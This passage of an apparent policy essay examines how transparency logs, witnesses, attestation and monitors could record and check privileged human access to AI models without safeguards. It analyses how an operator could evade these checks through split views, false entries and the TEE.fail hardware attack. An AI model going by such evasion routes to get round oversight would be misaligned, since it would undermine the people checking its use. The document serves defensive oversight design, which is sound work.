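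A single cosignature provides little evidence about the log. On the mailing list of Sigsum, a transparency log project, Niels argued that a reader must allow that it may be the witness's first. Two cosignatures from the same witness show that the later tree contains the earlier one. The client, the program that accepts or rejects a logged item, must therefore share witnesses with the monitors who read the entries. If clients and monitors rely on entirely different witnesses, the operator can show each set of witnesses its own tree, even though every witness signs honestly. Niels also suggested that a witness should stay anonymous until the operator has committed to a tree head, which would make it harder to sort witnesses into two groups.

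An operator could hide new log entries from a regulator by showing it the same three-entry tree head for months. This does not fork the log, because the old tree is part of the new one. Valsorda had to fix this problem in his own program in *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, and the easiest solution was to check the times on the cosignatures. A regulator could do the same by rejecting any tree head that witnesses had not signed within the past day, even if the log had not changed since.

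Witnessing now takes little work. Adding it to Valsorda's public directory of encryption keys changed 43 lines of code, and collecting the cosignatures delays each new tree head by less than a second. The operator registers the log with the Witness Network, which maintains public lists of logs. Witnesses read these lists and automatically start accepting requests from new logs. The gate from the previous section could use the same arrangement and require cosignatures on the tree head that covers the session's entry before decrypting the weights. A one-second delay would hardly matter there.

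Dependable witnesses are still scarce. Valsorda's default settings list three, run by Google's TrustFabric team, the VPN company Mullvad and his own firm, Geomys. Google describes the TrustFabric witness as a development witness that nobody should rely on for any reason, and was still preparing a production one. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns that bugs are fairly likely and that nobody will be woken if the witness goes down. Tillitis, which makes security hardware, does have a witness in production, and in December 2025 it invited other operators to have their logs cosigned (Tillitis, 2025).

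TrustFabric also developed the ArmoredWitness, a small device with open-source hardware and software that a volunteer can plug in and leave running. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* reports that trusted custodians around the world have 15 of them. It also acknowledges that the whole group depends on the reputation of one organisation, TrustFabric. Each firmware release goes into a transparency log, so TrustFabric could not change the devices without leaving a record. A flaw in the shared design could still affect all 15 at once.

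### How many witnesses must agree

Requiring every witness to sign would be safest, but then one broken machine could stop the log. Operators therefore require only a quorum, but if the quorum is too small, the log can again show different people different records.

Let N be the number of witnesses and f the number that are corrupt and will sign anything. A client accepts a tree head with k cosignatures, and a monitor checks m of them. Adding k and m counts each witness in both groups twice. Since only N witnesses exist, at least k + m − N of them must belong to both groups. To be sure that one of these is honest, there must be more of them than there are corrupt witnesses:

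```
k + m − N > f
k + m > N + f
```

An honest witness signs only one branch of the log, so if the same honest witness has signed for both the client and the monitor, the client and the monitor are seeing the same log. When the inequality fails, the operator can choose the two groups of witnesses so that every witness in both groups is corrupt.

Valsorda notes that if clients accept cosignatures from any 3 of 10 witnesses, monitors must regularly see cosignatures from at least 8. Three and eight add up to 11, one more than the number of witnesses, so at least one witness must have signed for both the client and the monitor. If monitors saw only seven, the operator could show one branch of the log to three honest witnesses and another to the other seven. Eight is enough only if no witness is corrupt, because with one corrupt witness the sum would have to exceed 11.

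| Witnesses (N) | Client requires (k) | Monitor checks (m) | Corrupt witnesses tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 7 | No guarantee even if all are honest |
| 10 | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| 10 | 3 | 10 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The fourth row is the policy of Valsorda's own service, which accepts any two of its three witnesses. If one is corrupt, it can sign both branches while the honest two each see and sign a different one, so both branches get two cosignatures. Geomys operates both the log and one of the witnesses, so if it were dishonest or an intruder took over its systems, the same party would control both. That may be acceptable for a demonstration, but it would be a serious mistake in an access log, where the operator is the main suspect. A witness run by the operator should always count towards f.

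McMillion requires a threshold of at least a majority when several third parties sign together, which makes any two quorums overlap. With an odd number of witnesses, though, a bare majority guarantees only one shared witness, which is no protection if that witness is corrupt. To tolerate f bad witnesses, any two quorums must share more than f. The log must also keep working if all f refuse to sign, so clients can require at most N − f cosignatures from N witnesses. If monitors check the same number, the overlap is large enough only when 2(N − f) > N + f, or N > 3f. Tolerating one bad witness therefore takes at least four witnesses, with three cosignatures required, and tolerating two takes at least seven, with five required.

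In an access log, the gate is the client, and the monitors might be a single regulator and one or two auditors. The operator would deal with each of them separately and could choose which cosignatures to send to each. With so few readers, anyone is unlikely to come across a cosignature from the other branch by chance. The readers should therefore collect cosignatures directly from the witnesses and require the number that the formula gives.

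These readers can take on most of the burden of collecting cosignatures because they can wait. A gate that requires nine of ten cosignatures will lock out legitimate users whenever two witnesses are offline, but a regulator who wants all ten can come back the next day for the last one. If the regulator requires every cosignature (m = N), the rule reduces to k > f, so an operator could fool the regulator only by corrupting every witness the gate relied on. With k at 5, the gate would still work with half of the witnesses offline, and the regulator would be safe against four corrupt ones. If a witness never delivers its cosignature, the regulator should investigate.

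### Witnesses that could fail together

The arithmetic treats f as a number of separate failures, but one cause can corrupt several witnesses. An access log might have ten witnesses, four of them run by laboratories that depend on grants from the same AI developer. If pressure from the developer could sway one of the four, it could probably sway the others, so f should be 4. If the gate and readers use the same quorum, it must be at least eight, because twice the quorum has to exceed 14, the number of witnesses plus f. But the four laboratories could then halt the log by declining to sign. Withstanding both kinds of failure would take 13 witnesses and a quorum of nine.

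A government can have the same effect as a funder, since it might order every witness in its territory to sign a second branch and keep it secret. This matters most in the coup scenarios, where officials may have something to hide. The obvious protection is to have witnesses in several countries, with no more than f of them under any one government.

Auditors who see inside an AI company normally sign confidentiality agreements, and a broadly worded one could stop an honest auditor from publishing two contradictory tree heads. Tree heads reveal only sizes, times and hashes, so an agreement could exempt them from secrecy without exposing anything about the model or its users. A regulator should insist on that exemption before relying on the auditor as a witness.

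Messaging apps offer the closest real comparison. They keep logs of their users' encryption keys so that a compromised server cannot secretly substitute an eavesdropper's key. Signal introduced such a system in August 2026. *Introducing Automatic Key Verification* (Yen, 2026) describes auditors that check each addition to the log and sign each state of it only once, so that two versions of the same state cannot both have valid signatures. The auditors therefore also act as witnesses. Signal, Cloudflare and the security firm Trail of Bits each run one of the three auditors. Trail of Bits (2026) wrote its own software from the specification instead of using Signal's.

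The app requires all three signatures, which corresponds to the fifth row of the table. Even if Signal's servers and its own auditor were both compromised, either outside firm could still block a split view if it stayed honest. The protection can be delayed because the app accepts signatures up to seven days old. Trail of Bits calculates that a malicious server could maintain a split view for at most a week before users saw warnings. McMillion attributes such allowances to the auditors' workload, since an auditor that had to approve every change immediately would slow down the whole service. An access log should set a shorter limit, because someone might need an unrestricted model for only one evening.

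The Next Web's *Cloudflare and Trail of Bits now audit who Signal says you are* points to a concentration of power, because Cloudflare has also audited WhatsApp's key log since September 2024 and now helps check private messaging for billions of people. According to the article, Trail of Bits' involvement addresses this concern well in Signal's case, but it is unclear whether two outside auditors are enough. All three of Signal's auditors are American, so one government could serve orders on all of them.

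Trail of Bits does the work unpaid, which removes one source of pressure but makes the arrangement depend on the firm's continued goodwill. An access log that needed witnesses for decades might do better with an endowment or a public budget that the developer could not cut.

Even apps with billions of users have found few outside auditors. *Auditing Key Transparency*, a presentation by Galicer, Meunier and Lewi, engineers from Cloudflare and WhatsApp, attributes the shortage to a lack of expertise, the number of incompatible designs and the cost of auditing at that scale. WhatsApp's log is supposed to publish an update every 30 seconds. When publication failed, the backlog made the proofs six times larger than usual, more than Cloudflare had planned for, and in several incidents Cloudflare had to stop signing for a while. Apple's key log, which takes in more than two billion entries a week,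 launched in 2023 with only an internal auditing service.

### Witnesses who never see the entries

These difficulties come mostly from the work auditors do beyond witnessing. Trail of Bits keeps its own copy of Signal's whole key map and updates it with every new entry, while a pure witness does neither. Meunier's *A witness ecosystem* separates the two roles and notes that one witness can serve many logs, whereas an auditor has to know the design of each log it checks.

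An access log with a thousand entries a day puts very little load on a witness. After a year the log has 365,000 entries, and a consistency proof takes at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. A witness that signs every hour would receive about 15 kilobytes of proofs a day. Any university department could handle that on an old computer and cosign several other developers' logs on the same machine.

Witnesses also don't need permission to read the log's entries. Some entries, such as those about a classified project or an unrepaired security flaw, may be suitable for only a few readers. A witness receives the tree's size, its root, the time and a few hashes. It cannot reconstruct any entry from these as long as the entries contain enough random data to prevent guessing. A foreign regulator, a civil liberties group or a rival AI company could therefore serve as a witness without a security clearance.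 The few people who read the entries would then know that the gate had accepted the same list they see. Hardwitness, a product aimed at AI safety institutes and regulators, is already based on the assumption that each institution would run its own witness.

Witnesses would still learn how fast the log grows. A competitor who saw a jump from ten entries a day to four hundred could infer that a developer had begun testing a new model. Signing once a day instead of once a minute would hide the hours of work, but if the gate waits for a cosigned tree head, users would have to wait until the next day for a session. The operator could also add dummy entries to obscure the total, but readers would then need some way to tell a dummy from a record that someone had blanked out.

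## Whether the entries are true

Witnesses can ensure that everyone sees the same log, but not that its entries are true. Suppose staff member 0417 uses the model on the evening of 14 September to plan a break-in at a former employer, and gives the reason as a test of the model's ability to write attack code. The operator adds the entry, the witnesses sign the tree head, and every proof succeeds, even though the stated reason is false.

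Certificate logs largely avoid false entries because they hold the same issuer-signed contents that an attacker would have to show to a browser. If the attacker logged a harmless certificate and used a different one, the timestamp would not match and the browser would reject it. An access log entry only describes a session that took place elsewhere, and the session works just as well if the description is wrong.

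The transparency.dev article *Transparency Logs* warns that "lies can also be recorded in logs." It separates three checks on the log's operator (that an entry is present, that nothing earlier has changed and that everyone sees the same list) from a fourth check on the entries themselves. Someone who completes the first three no longer has to trust the operator, but may still believe a false entry.

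### Who claims what, and who can check it

Engineers who design transparency logs use a scheme called the claimant model to work out who could make that fourth check. It comes from the documentation of Trillian, Google's open-source software for running logs. *Claimant Model In-Depth* explains that designers of new logs had been copying Certificate Transparency, and that small differences in who does what could undermine the security of their copies.

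Trillian's *Claimant Model* defines four roles. A claimant makes a claim as a signed statement. A believer acts on the claim in a way it would not if the claim were false. A verifier can check whether the claim is true, and reports false claims to an arbiter, who can act against the claimant. The believer usually cannot check the claim, so the log's purpose is to let the verifier find it.

| | Certificate | Sample access entry |
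|---|---|---|
| Claim | "I am authorised to certify this key for example.com" | "Staff member 0417 used model A without safeguards at 21:40 on 14 September, to test its ability to write attack code, and the conversation has this hash" |
| Statement | The certificate | The signed entry |
| Claimant | The certificate authority | The AI developer |
| Believer | The visitor's browser | A regulator who reads the entry and decides not to investigate |
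| Verifier | The domain's owner | Nobody, for the claim as a whole |
| Arbiter | The browser's maker | A regulator or court with power over the developer |

The claim in a certificate can be false too. DigiNotar's forged certificate falsely indicated that Google had authorised it, but Google could have recognised the forgery at once. Some other logs are even easier to check. Anyone can confirm that the Go programming language's log of software packages doesn't list the same version of a package with two different hashes. With an access entry, only the user and perhaps the developer know what happened, and both may have something to hide.

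Trillian also requires that a claim be falsifiable and that a reader be able to reconstruct it from the statement alone. The sample entry fails the second requirement because a reader can't identify "staff member 0417" without the staff list. If a claim has several parts, each part needs someone who can verify it. The sample entry has five parts, and no single remedy covers them all. A false entry is not always a lie. Trillian lists software bugs and human error among the causes of false claims, along with greed, coercion and stolen keys.

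### Registering a statement without vouching for it

The Internet Engineering Task Force has built the same separation into a general standard called Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT). In *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues treat Certificate Transparency as one case of a design that can log any signed statement, such as a software security report. The issuer signs the statement and sends it to a log. The log's operator checks the signature, applies any further admission rules, adds the statement and returns a receipt.

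Birkholz and colleagues compare registration to notarisation and state that "registering a Statement only proves it was produced by an Issuer". The operator may be unable to read the statement, because the issuer can encrypt it or submit only a hash. An issuer who discovers a mistake logs a new statement on the same subject, and the old one stays in the log.

Other issuers can log statements that contradict the first, and readers decide whom to believe. In an access log, a cloud host could log its own statement about each session, which readers could compare with the developer's. An operator could also help by refusing entries that lack the user's signature or a project number. SCITT requires operators to log their admission rules, so nobody could relax them unnoticed.

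### The time

A developer might backdate an entry to make a session look older than the rule it broke. Witnesses limit this because they sign each tree head together with the current time. If they signed a tree head covering entry 3 at 21:45, the entry existed by then. The entry must also contain something nobody could have known sooner, such as the root hash from 21:35, to establish the earliest time it could have been written. Entry 3 must then have been written between 21:35 and 21:45.

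Published hashes protect against backdating even if the signing keys are stolen. A thief can sign a backdated record but cannot insert it before a published hash that already covers a different history, according to *Verifiable AI Governance and Data Privacy Records* (Reilly, 2026), a draft standard for registers of an organisation's AI systems.

These limits apply only to the entry, so staff member 0417 could finish with the model at 18:00 and not log the session until 21:40. The gate described earlier would prevent this because it blocks access to the model until the log contains the entry. Without a gate, an investigator would need the server's records of when the model ran.

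### The person

An entry can name the wrong person because someone borrowed a login or the developer entered a different number. American police have had this problem with Flock, a company whose roadside cameras record passing licence plates. Officers can search the records for a car, and the system logs each search with a stated reason. In September 2026, prosecutors charged five Indianapolis officers with misusing the technology, according to ABC News' *5 Indianapolis police officers charged with misusing license plate readers* (2026). The Institute for Justice, a civil liberties law firm, keeps a list of cases in *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* (2026). It includes an Indianapolis officer who allegedly used a colleague's login to track his ex-wife more than 1,000 times, in which case the log would have named the colleague each time.

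A hardware security key makes entries harder to forge. It is a small device that holds a private key, never reveals that key, and signs only when someone touches the device. If every entry needed a signature from 0417's device, neither a password thief nor the developer's own software could produce that signature alone. But the signature shows only that the device signed, and a colleague could have borrowed it. Many of these devices also have no screen, so malicious software on a laptop could display one entry and have the device sign another.

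The developer also controls the list that links each device to a staff number, and could register a device to an employee who does not exist. An outside auditor should compare the list with payroll records, and the log should include every change to the list.

Employees can check some entries themselves. If the employee logged as 0417 received a notice of each entry under that number, they could dispute any false ones. An employee who was complicit in a false entry would stay silent, so investigators would have to look for contradictions in other records, such as the building's door records.

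### The model version, and how attestation works

A log entry might name the ordinary version of model A when the server was running the version without safeguards. Beshane's logging system would not detect this, because it records the model, user and time supplied by the calling program without authenticating them. Replacing the model's name with a hash of its weights helps only if something trustworthy computed the hash.

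Remote attestation, which phones already use to check Apple's and Meta's servers, is meant to provide that. The following steps adapt Bicakci's description to an access log:

1. A protected area of the serving machine starts up, and the processor hashes the code and settings loaded there. This hash is called the measurement.
2. The measured code hashes the model's weights as it loads them.
3. The verifier, which could be the gate or an inspector's computer, sends the machine a random number.
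4. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, the hash of the weights and the random number, using a key that the chip maker has certified.
5. The verifier checks that the signature leads back to the chip maker, that the measurement matches approved software and that the random number is the one it sent. It then compares the hash of the weights with the hash on file for the model named in the entry.

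If the entry includes the report, a reader has evidence of which model was loaded that does not depend on the developer's word. A hash identifies a file but does not show how the model behaves, so an independent tester has to check whether the model with that hash refuses dangerous requests. Some safeguards are instructions or filters outside the weights, so the measurement has to cover those as well. The measurement also describes the software only as it started, so it would not change if an attacker exploited a flaw an hour later.

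Physical attacks are a more serious limit. SecurityWeek reported that researchers at Purdue and Georgia Tech placed a small device between a server's processor and its memory, then used the data it captured to extract secret keys from Intel's and AMD's protected environments. An attacker can also use the stolen attestation keys to defeat NVIDIA's protection and run AI models outside the protected area. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) includes a description of the attack, called TEE.fail, as cheap and simple. It takes three minutes but also requires control of the operating system's kernel.

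The company that owns the server could do this, though an employee working from a laptop could not, so attestation protects much less against the company. Housing the machines with a host independent of the developer would help.

### The conversation

The content hash in the sample entry is a commitment to one version of the conversation. Reilly gives an exact formula for such commitments, which works for any field:

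```
commitment = SHA-256(field name || 0x00 || salt || 0x00 || value)
```

The salt is random data, at least 128 bits long and different for every field, that prevents guessing. *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026), a draft for logging requests that AI systems refuse, uses plain hashes of prompts and acknowledges that someone with a list of likely prompts could identify them. The field name stops a developer from passing off one field's commitment as another's.

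Because each field has its own salt, the developer can open one commitment to an inspector and keep the others closed. A matching hash proves that the inspector has the text the developer committed to on 14 September, but not that the text is the real conversation, because someone could have written a harmless transcript that evening and hashed that instead. To prevent this, the attested serving software should compute the hash itself and include it in a signed report. Bicakci's design for grant proposals does something similar.

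A developer can also destroy the conversation or the salt. Reilly allows this so that organisations can erase personal data while the log stays intact, and requires a record of each erasure. In an access log, the same procedure could destroy evidence. The rules should therefore set a minimum period for keeping the conversation and treat failure to open a commitment within that period as a violation.

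Reilly's draft would not allow the sample entry. It bans commitments to prompts because a commitment can confirm a correct guess, and it bans records of which individual used a system because the register could then be used to monitor staff. An access log needs both, so these objections are a reason to limit the log to people with privileged access.

### Records that someone else keeps

Reilly advises readers to compare a register with independent signals such as spending and network traffic. For AI use, computing records are an obvious candidate. If a cloud host records much more activity than the logged sessions could have caused, some entries are false or missing.

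This works for large discrepancies but not for one person's evening. Suppose a conversation runs to 100,000 tokens (fragments of words), and the model uses a trillion parameters for each token, with two arithmetic operations per parameter. With invented but plausible figures for the chips:

```
operations    = 100,000 × 10^12 × 2             = 2 × 10^17
time on chip  = 2 × 10^17 / (3 × 10^14 per sec) ≈ 11 minutes
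daily total   = 100,000 chips × 1,440 minutes   = 144 million chip-minutes
```

The conversation accounts for less than a ten-millionth of the day's computing, too little to show up in a total. Comparing the log with computing records is more useful for a single machine. If only two servers can load the version without safeguards, and one was busy from 18:00 to 20:00 with no session in the log, an investigator can ask about those two hours. The computing records must come from someone who does not answer to the developer, or the same person could falsify both them and the log.

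### The stated reason

The reason field describes what the user intended, which no signature, hash or attestation can verify; a signature on it proves only that the user gave that reason. Every other field describes something that a device could in principle observe.

The Flock searches show what people write when a system requires a reason. Kilmer reported for the news site Urban Milwaukee that a Milwaukee officer who had searched for his partner's plate 124 times gave "investigation" as the reason for all his searches. The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool for stalking* (2026) found at least 50 officers whom authorities had charged with or accused of misusing licence-plate readers. According to a criminal complaint, one of them, in Wisconsin, admitted labelling searches for his girlfriend's car as "welfare" checks. He has pleaded not guilty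 to misconduct in office.

An Idaho sheriff searched for his wife's car several times a day and later said he was checking the system's reliability. The state's attorney general concluded that he could not prove a crime beyond a reasonable doubt. The reason recorded in staff member 0417's entry is also a test of the system. That would be harder to disprove at an AI company, where testing what a model can do is a real job.

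Some privacy advocates want Flock to require a criminal case number for every search. An AI access log could similarly require the number of an approved project. An auditor could then check whether the project exists, whether 0417 belongs to it, and whether it needs a model without safeguards. A false reason would have to fit an actual project, but 0417 could still use an approved test of attack code as cover for an attack on the former employer.

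If a second person must sign each entry, a user who wants to log a false one has to deceive or recruit that person. The second person can confirm that the plan looks sensible, but does not know what the user will type an hour later. The signature is also worth little if the user is the signer's boss. The Institute for Justice lists an Illinois police chief who allegedly told other officers to track his ex-wife. The second signer should therefore work outside the user's chain of command, which for a chief executive means outside the company.

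The rest of the record is usually the best evidence of whether a stated reason is true. In one Georgia case, The Washington Post found that a police chief had searched for the cars of his former girlfriend and her daughter roughly 600 times, often between midnight and 4 a.m., a pattern that few investigations would explain. For a model, the conversation may contradict the reason. If 0417 asked about the former employer's network by name, it was probably not a routine test, but if the questions were only about how to exploit a common kind of server, the conversation would fit both a test and an attack.

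### Whether a recorded lie is still useful

Defenders of such logs can reply that even a false entry is useful. Reilly concedes that a register cannot detect a determined liar, but says it can make the lie "fixed in time and attributable". Suppose the former employer discovers a break-in six weeks later and investigators trace it to 0417. Without a log, 0417 could wait to hear what they had found and then offer an explanation to fit. But 0417 already entered an explanation in the log on 14 September, before knowing what evidence would turn up. An honest employee benefits too, because an explanation recorded before an accusation is more credible than one given afterwards.

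This works only if the entry is specific enough for later evidence to contradict it. Almost any session could be described as "investigation" or "safety testing". An entry such as "testing attack code against the company's own practice network, project 212" can be checked, because records from that network would show whether the test took place. The log should therefore require a specific reason before the session starts. Kamimura applies a similar rule to AI refusals, where the system must record each request before evaluating its safety, so that it cannot log only the harmless ones.

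Evidence that an entry is false must also be kept where whoever falsified the entry cannot alter or delete it. If the developer holds the conversation, the server records and the door records, a dishonest management can change them all to match the entry. It cannot change the former employer's records of the break-in, but many uses of a model leave no victim with records to compare with the entry.

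Finally, knowingly false entries must be punishable. The Idaho attorney general pointed out that misusing licence-plate data is not in itself a crime in the state. A law against knowingly false entries would let prosecutors convict 0417 for lying about the session without proving what 0417 did with the model's answers. The law would be weakest as a deterrent against people planning to seize power, who may expect to control the prosecutors by the time anyone compares the entry with the evidence.

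## Who would notice an illegitimate entry

An access entry can be accurate in every field and still record something that should not have happened. Staff member 0417 might open the version of model A that has no safeguards without anyone's permission, and the log might record this correctly. The log helps in such a case only if a reader recognises the problem. For a certificate, that reader is usually the domain's owner, who knows which certificates it ordered and has a reason to look for others, since an attacker could use them to deceive the domain's visitors.

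### How certificate monitoring works

A monitor downloads every new entry from the logs, checks that no earlier entries have been changed or removed, and alerts a customer when a certificate names one of the customer's domains. The monitor cannot tell whether the certificate is legitimate, because, as Treitz and Künnemann (2026) explain in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, that depends on what the customer knows. Suppose the owner of example.com buys its certificates from one authority and receives an alert about a certificate from another. The owner can see that something is wrong by comparing the alert with a list of its own orders, without needing to understand attacks.

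A forger cannot avoid this comparison by leaving the name out, because browsers accept a certificate only for the names it contains. A complete search for example.com therefore finds every certificate that could harm it. The security blog Educated Guesswork says that the owner's task is to make sure it recognises every published certificate, and that other people may check too.

Other transparency logs have different judges. The examples below come from transparency.dev, except for messaging keys, which the IETF's *Key Transparency* (2023) describes:

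| Log | What an entry contains | Who can judge it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Go checksum database | A software package, its version and a hash | Anyone, by looking for one version with two hashes |
| USB Armory firmware | A version of the source code, the build tools and a hash of the resulting program | Anyone, by building the program again and comparing hashes |
| Sigstore, a service for signing software | An identity, a certificate and a signature | The identity's owner, who knows whether they signed |
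| Web certificates | A domain and its key | The domain's owner, who knows what it ordered |
| Messaging keys | An account and its keys | The account holder, who knows their own devices |

A computer can check every entry in the Go and USB Armory logs using only public information. Some rules for an access log could be checked the same way, such as that every session that opened also closed, or that nobody had two sessions at once. But whether 0417 had permission is private, so someone who knows has to read the entry. Transparency.dev compares an unread log to security cameras in a shop where nobody watches the screens, so the footage only helps to reconstruct a theft after the thief has left.

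### Symantec's certificates for google.com

On 14 September 2015 Thawte, a brand of the certificate authority Symantec, issued a precertificate for google.com and www.google.com that Google had neither requested nor authorised. *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015) reports that Google found it in the logs. It was an extended-validation precertificate, the only type for which Chrome then required logging. Symantec had made it during an internal test, and it was valid for one day. Symantec had dismissed staff over it within five days (Markham, 2015, *Pre-cert misissuance*).

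The logs also helped Google test Symantec's explanation. Symantec reported 23 test certificates issued without the domain owners' knowledge, covering five organisations that included Google and the browser maker Opera. Google's engineers then found several more questionable certificates in a few minutes, using only the logs (Sleevi, 2015, *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*). Symantec audited itself again and, on 12 October, announced another 164 certificates for 76 domains and 2,458 for unregistered domains, which had no owners who could have raised the alarm.

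Opera did not learn of the certificates for opera.com until it was told about them the week after Google's discovery, according to Opera's *Misissued certificates*. Domain owners who read every log could still have missed certificates of the ordinary types, because Symantec did not yet have to log them. Google closed this gap by requiring Symantec to log all its new certificates from 1 June 2016.

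A more serious case emerged in January 2017, when a post on a public Mozilla forum drew attention to more questionable certificates. The investigation found that Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight. Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) describes this as separate from the 2015 incident but part of a pattern that led the Chrome team to lose confidence in Symantec. Symantec announced that it would sell its certificate business to DigiCert. Chrome stopped trusting Symantec's old certificates in stages, ending with version 70, which began to reach users in October 2018 (Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* lists the steps).

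Google was unusually well placed to monitor the logs and act on what it found. It owned the domain, ran some of the logs and could punish the certificate authority through its browser. Few domain owners run a log or make a browser.

### Fina's certificates for 1.1.1.1

Ten years later Cloudflare, which runs certificate logs and alerts its customers to suspicious certificates, missed a series of bad certificates for its own service at the address 1.1.1.1. Millions of devices use this service to look up the numerical addresses of websites. They reach it by number, so its certificate has to contain the number as well as a name. An attacker with a false certificate for 1.1.1.1 could intercept a device's lookups and direct it to the wrong machines.

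Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve such certificates between February 2024 and August 2025 without Cloudflare's permission, and all twelve were in the public logs. Fina revoked the first after 33 minutes, but others stayed valid for months. The certificates named a fictional organisation, TEST D.D., and included domains such as test1.hr, most of them unregistered.

Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) gives the sequence of events. Someone posted about a possible unauthorised certificate on the forum Hacker News on 1 September 2025. Over the next two days, Cloudflare received two reports through its programme for disclosing security flaws and misjudged both. The case became widely known on 3 September, when a message on a public mailing list reached the right team. That day, Youfu Zhang posted *Incident Report*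 (2025) to Mozilla's security policy list, describing the certificates and pointing out that three were still valid. Fina revoked those three the next morning.

"We failed three times," Cloudflare wrote about its own monitoring. Its system did not send alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses. Cloudflare also had not filtered its alerts well enough, and it owned too many names for its staff to keep up with reviewing the alerts by hand. Because the alerts were so noisy, it had not switched them on for all its domains.

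Users of Chrome, Firefox and Safari were not exposed under default settings, because Google, Mozilla and Apple did not trust Fina as a certificate authority. Microsoft did trust it, and the blog Unmitigated Risk (2025) concludes that the danger was limited to software that relies on the Windows list, such as Microsoft's Edge browser. An attacker would also have needed the private key and a way to intercept traffic. Cloudflare found no evidence of an attack but says it cannot reliably detect some kinds of interception.

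The discovery also depended on luck. Most programs that look up addresses do not require certificates to be logged, so Fina could have left these certificates out of the logs and they would still have worked in those programs on machines that trusted Fina.

Perincic reports in *Financijska agencija (Fina): Mis-issued certificates* that Fina learned of the certificates from Cloudflare and Microsoft. Its periodic audits had concentrated on certificates requested by customers and given too little attention to its own test certificates. Fina counted thirteen bad certificates in all, including one for 2.2.2.2, an Oracle address, that an outsider had spotted. By the day after Zhang's post, other members of the list had found further Fina certificates with private network addresses, missing domain endings and spaces in the names.

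According to Unmitigated Risk, Fina had only about 201 unexpired certificates. One person could have read them all in an afternoon, but nobody was responsible for doing so. A log of privileged AI access might also go unread for a year and a half, even if it is short.

### Monitors that miss entries

Most domain owners rely on someone else's monitor because they cannot process the logs themselves. The logs received about 6 million new records a day in 2018 and 15 million in 2022 (Sun, Lin et al., 2024, *Certificate Transparency Revisited*). If the monitor misses a certificate, the owner knows no more than if it had never been logged.

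Li, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Certificate Transparency in the Wild*, tested five monitors that offered a search service. They searched for the certificates of 6,000 websites and combined the results from all five monitors to make a reference list for each site. They then calculated how much of the combined list each monitor had missed. Two of the six groups of sites show the range:

| Monitor | Missing for the 1,000 most popular sites | Missing for 1,000 sites ranked between 100,000 and 500,000 |
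|---|---|---|
| Censys | 12.6% | 0.1% |
| crt.sh | 14.4% | 0.4% |
| Facebook | 34.0% | 5.7% |
| SSLMate | 47.1% | 0.4% |
| Google | 52.3% | 8.6% |

The true gaps could be larger, since a certificate that all five monitors missed would not be on the reference list. Li and colleagues traced some omissions to backlogs. At crt.sh, some records had gone unprocessed for more than a year.

Andrew Ayer, who founded SSLMate, disputes the findings about his service. In *Reliability of Monitors*, a discussion started by Kimura (2023), he wrote that the researchers had read only the first page of long results and had counted certificates that no browser would accept. He said they could not name a single valid certificate that his monitor had missed. Ayer has a commercial interest, but the table partly supports him. The share of certificates missing from SSLMate's results falls from 47.1 to 0.4 per cent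 for less popular sites, which suggests a problem with very long result lists rather than random losses. His reply does not cover the other four monitors.

Later work found faults that are harder to dispute. Sun and colleagues built a "watcher" program that sends the same searches to several monitors and compares the results. In a 52-day trial in 2020 and follow-up experiments, they found 14 potential flaws in six monitors. One monitor, Entrust's search service, treated capital and lowercase letters as different. An attacker could have obtained a certificate for "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm", which browsers treat as www.facebook.com, and a search for the usual spelling would not have found it.

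In the same discussion with Ayer, Matt Palmer argued that the remedy for an unreliable monitor is a contract that guarantees complete results. Such a contract compensates customers only for omissions they discover, and they need some way other than the monitor to discover them.

### Why a search result cannot be proved complete

Suppose staff member 0417 wants to see every session logged under that number on 14 September. Two of the log's seven entries match, entries 3 and 5. A dishonest search service returns only entry 3, with the inclusion proof c, g and l. The proof and the signed tree head are both valid, because entry 3 is in the log, but neither shows that entry 5 also matches.

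This is because the tree lists entries in the order they arrived, so a match could be anywhere, and ruling out another one requires reading all seven. Transparency.dev therefore advises anyone who verifies entries to download the whole log, even if only a few entries concern them. Downloading everything is easy with a thousand access entries a day, but not with the web's certificates.

A verifiable index would make the search itself checkable. It works like the index of a book, with search terms that point to positions in the log. Transparency.dev's *Verifiable Index* describes an early, experimental design. A published rule, called the map function, reads each entry and decides which terms it belongs under. If the rule selects the staff number, the index for 14 September is:

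```
0102 → 0, 2
0231 → 4
0388 → 1, 6
0417 → 3, 5
```

The index is stored in a separate hash tree, arranged by search term, and the operator publishes its root. A search for 0417 now returns the whole list "3, 5" with a proof that the searcher can check against this root. If the operator deletes the 5, the root changes. Anyone can download the log, rebuild the index by the same rule and compare roots, so one honest party with enough computing power can check the index for everyone who uses it. The operator must also show everyone the same root, which witnesses can ensure. A related prototype, *Verifiable Map for CT Logs*, can also prove that a log has no entry for a given domain. In 2017, *Verifiable Light-Weight Monitoring for Certificate Transparency Logs* proposed verifiable notifications so that subscribers would not have to trust their monitor.

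Valsorda, who is working on the current design, expected it to be ready for production before the end of 2026.

The map function determines what even a perfect index can find. A function that extracted only domain names would have left out the IP address 1.1.1.1, and Cloudflare would have missed Fina's certificates again. A function that kept capital letters would have repeated Entrust's mistake. If 0417 ran a session under a colleague's number, an access log's index would list the session under the colleague.

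### Who could judge an access entry

The former employer would be best placed to recognize 0417's planned break-in as illegitimate, because it knows that it never agreed to an attack. But the entry does not name the employer. The log's rules could require the entry for every test of attack code to name the target network, so that the network's owner could search for its name. 0417 could still name a permitted target and attack the former employer instead.

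Other readers know something about whether a session was legitimate, and each needs to see different information:

| Reader | What the reader knows | What the entry must show this reader |
|---|---|---|
| Person named | Whether they opened the session | A code they can recognise, the time and the model |
| Supervisor | What work they assigned | Person, project, model and duration |
| Customer | Whether they asked staff to look at their data | A code for the customer whose data staff opened |
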